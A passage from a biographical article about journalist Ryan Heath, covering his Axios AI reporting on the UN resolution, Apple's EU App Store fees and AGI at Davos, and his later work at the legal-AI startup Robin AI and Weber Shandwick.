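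By then the Americans had accepted comments and changes from 120 countries and won over China, which co-sponsored the resolution along with more than 100 other governments. At the request of developing countries, the text now recognized that AI threatens jobs and that nobody can use it fairly without electricity and broadband. The Assembly adopted the resolution that month. According to UN News (2024), the resolution urged governments to help developing countries close the digital divide. In 2026 it remains a non-binding statement of principles.

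### A middle road, and Apple's fees

Heath wrote "AI's road to reality" probably in December 2023 or January 2024. According to the Benton Institute's summary, he described a middle road for adopting AI that was "taking shape" and that avoided the argument between people who feared humanity could lose control of AI and people who wanted to seize its benefits at full speed. He was describing what AI users were doing rather than recommending it, and the summary does not give his own position on the argument.

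Heath's article "How AI can put mistakes into overdrive", published a few months earlier, reported on a study of more than 750 strategy consultants. AI helped them work faster and produce better results on many tasks, but made them less likely to reach correct answers on tasks of similar difficulty that were beyond the model's abilities. A company could therefore gain a lot from AI and still need to learn where not to use it.

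Businesses did take something like this middle road, but it has not been smooth. In July 2026, Axios' *AI's messy middle* described dozens of chief executives as hopeful but frustrated, because AI had become extremely powerful but was also expensive, fast-changing and hard to connect to their existing systems. The argument about losing control also continues. In September 2026, Axios reported that many people who build AI fear it could severely damage or destroy humanity, while most people find it only modestly useful.

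Of Heath's Axios articles, *Tech rivals hound Apple over EU App Store plans* (31 January 2024) was the closest to his Brussels work. The EU's Digital Markets Act obliges six large technology companies, which it calls gatekeepers, to open their platforms to competitors. The companies decide how to comply, and Apple had just announced its plan. Developers could use other app stores and avoid Apple's payment system, but Apple would still charge a commission and add new fees. Anyone opening a rival store would need a €1 million bank letter of credit every year. Nikita Bier, who had created a popular app for teenagers, calculated that Apple could take $6.2 million from $10 million of European sales.

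Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Axios that if Apple's system was still basically intact in five years, the law would have had no meaningful impact. Tim Sweeney of Epic Games called the plan a "horror show", and Daniel Ek of Spotify called it "a new low, even for them". Apple replied that 99% of developers would pay the same or less, and that the law would make its system less secure for Europeans.

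Most of these critics had money at stake, as Heath made clear in Clegg's case. Meta expected to benefit from the law at Apple's expense, but it was also a gatekeeper and disliked a demand that WhatsApp work with Apple's iMessage. Apple's 99% figure and Bier's figure could both be correct, because a few large developers can bring in much of the money while making up a tiny share of all developers. Apple's figure therefore does not address the main complaint.

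The EU kept up the pressure after Heath left journalism. In September 2024 the Commission opened two proceedings to make Apple's devices work better with competing technology, according to Axios' *Apple's standoff with EU regulators enters new phase* (2024). In 2025 it fined Apple €500 million for stopping developers from directing users to other ways of paying, according to *Apple to Announce More App Store Concessions for the EU* (2025), a post on iPhoneWalle, a minor Apple news site. Clegg's five-year test ends in January 2029, so at the end of 2026 it still has about two years to run.

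### Bletchley, San Francisco and Davos

The British government held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) covered the resulting agreement among 27 governments to test AI models before and after release, but there is no evidence that Heath worked on the article. He mentioned the summit briefly in his report on the UN. A week after the summit, he interviewed Tom Siebel, chief executive of the software company C3.ai, in San Francisco at the first AI+ Summit, a conference that Axios had named after the newsletter. Siebel told him he saw no reason to believe that OpenAI, Microsoft, Facebook or Google would win the competition in AI, Axios reported the next day.

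Heath's work at Davos is much better documented. He signed the 16 and 18 January 2024 editions of Axios' *AI+* from the World Economic Forum, where he had already worked for Politico. In the second, he wrote that the town was "still drowning in AI". He kept some of the Brussels Playbook's humor. One edition ends with a reader's complaint about a $50 bottle of water from room service, and after the forum he and Fried opened the 22 January edition with a recommendation for the Lindt chocolate museum in Zurich.

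The main article that day, by Scott Rosenberg and Heath, was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can reason as well as people across many kinds of task. Mark Zuckerberg had just said that Meta would try to build it, which put Meta in a race with Google and OpenAI. Rosenberg and Heath objected that none of these companies could clearly define AGI or explain how they would know they had achieved it. They quoted Zuckerberg admitting that he had no short definition. They also quoted Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said in Davos that AI was "nowhere near human level intelligence" and that he would be happy to see it become as smart as a cat by the end of his career.

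LeCun's remark now looks much too cautious about what AI software could do. In 2026 Axios called AI more powerful than anyone had thought possible two years earlier. The point about definitions has held up better, because a company can build a very capable system even if people don't agree on whether it counts as AGI.

### Leaving for Robin AI

In his last week at Axios, Heath travelled to Washington, where Axios was a media partner of an AI exhibition run by a project of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. He signed the 7 May 2024 edition of Axios' *AI+* newsletter from there. In a farewell at the top of the 10 May edition, he wrote that he had spent "an amazing year getting to understand, use and explain AI", and that, like many of his readers, he had "caught the AI bug" and was leaving for an AI startup, which he did not name.

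Robin AI (2024) announced on 29 May that Heath was its new head of communications. Richard Robinson, a former lawyer at Clifford Chance, and James Clough, a machine learning researcher, had founded the company in 2019. Its software helped lawyers draft and negotiate contracts and search old ones. It worked inside Microsoft Word and used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The company claimed that the software could cut contract review time by 85%. Of its more than 130 staff, 60 were legal professionals who helped large customers with their contracts. O'Dwyer's listed Pfizer, PepsiCo and UBS among its customers, and reported that investors led by Temasek, a Singaporean investment company, had put in $26 million that January.

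In the company's announcement, Heath said he chose Robin AI over its rivals because he admired the team and because the company delivered "AI that works", with major gains "without compromising safety or accuracy". These are among the few plain opinions about AI under his own name from that period, but he gave them as an employee whose job was to promote the product. His Axios articles are a poor guide to his personal views because he wrote some of them with colleagues and all of them in a format that requires a "Yes, but" counterpoint.

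When reporters join an industry they have covered, readers may wonder whether they wrote about it more favorably in the hope of a job. Before he left Axios, Heath told his readers which industry he was joining, but not which company. None of the Axios articles that the Benton Institute lists under his name is about Robin AI or legal software, and his pieces on the Senate hearing and on AGI did not treat AI executives leniently.

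Weber Shandwick describes the job differently, as heading Robin AI's expansion into the United States. The two descriptions overlap, since Robinson said he wanted Heath's help to "further establish our messaging in the US", and Heath lives in New York. But Robin AI already earned 75% of its revenue from the United States when Heath arrived, and it later hired a chief revenue officer, Allan Walters, to drive its growth. Robin AI's press page, which includes the news of Walters's appointment, lists Heath as head of PR and communications. Heath most likely ran publicity for the American expansion. His biographies do not give the date he left.

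Robin AI had raised at least $61.5 million by late 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Brings Former Robin AI Legal Tech Employees Into Fold* (2026), but failed to raise more in 2025 and went up for a distressed sale that October. Legal IT Insider's *Scissero's acquisition of Robin AI* reported that the company then had about $10 million in annual recurring revenue and had made significant losses for three years. It also reported insiders' complaints about internal politics. Nothing connects Heath to these problems.

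In December 2025 Scissero, another legal services company, took over Robin AI's contract-review service and about 70 of its staff. Artificial Lawyer's *The Scissero-Robin AI Deal + Mathias Strasser Interview* (2025) reported that Robinson and the technology group did not go with them, partly because Scissero was developing its own legal AI. Microsoft then hired at least 18 former employees, including Robin AI's chief technology officer. They joined the team behind Word, the program they had built their product for, according to Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft hires raft of Robin AI engineers to bolster its Word team*. Robin AI's business failure therefore doesn't mean that its technology was bad, but the hires don't confirm Heath's praise of it either.

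Heath has since joined the Global Senior Advisors Council at Weber Advisory, part of the public relations firm Weber Shandwick. The council has more than a dozen members from politics, business and academia, who advise chief executives on political, cultural and reputational problems, according to Weber Shandwick's *Global Senior Advisors Council*. The work resembles what he did at Edelman before Politico. Weber Shandwick's undated biography of him gives no start date for the role and lists no newer one.
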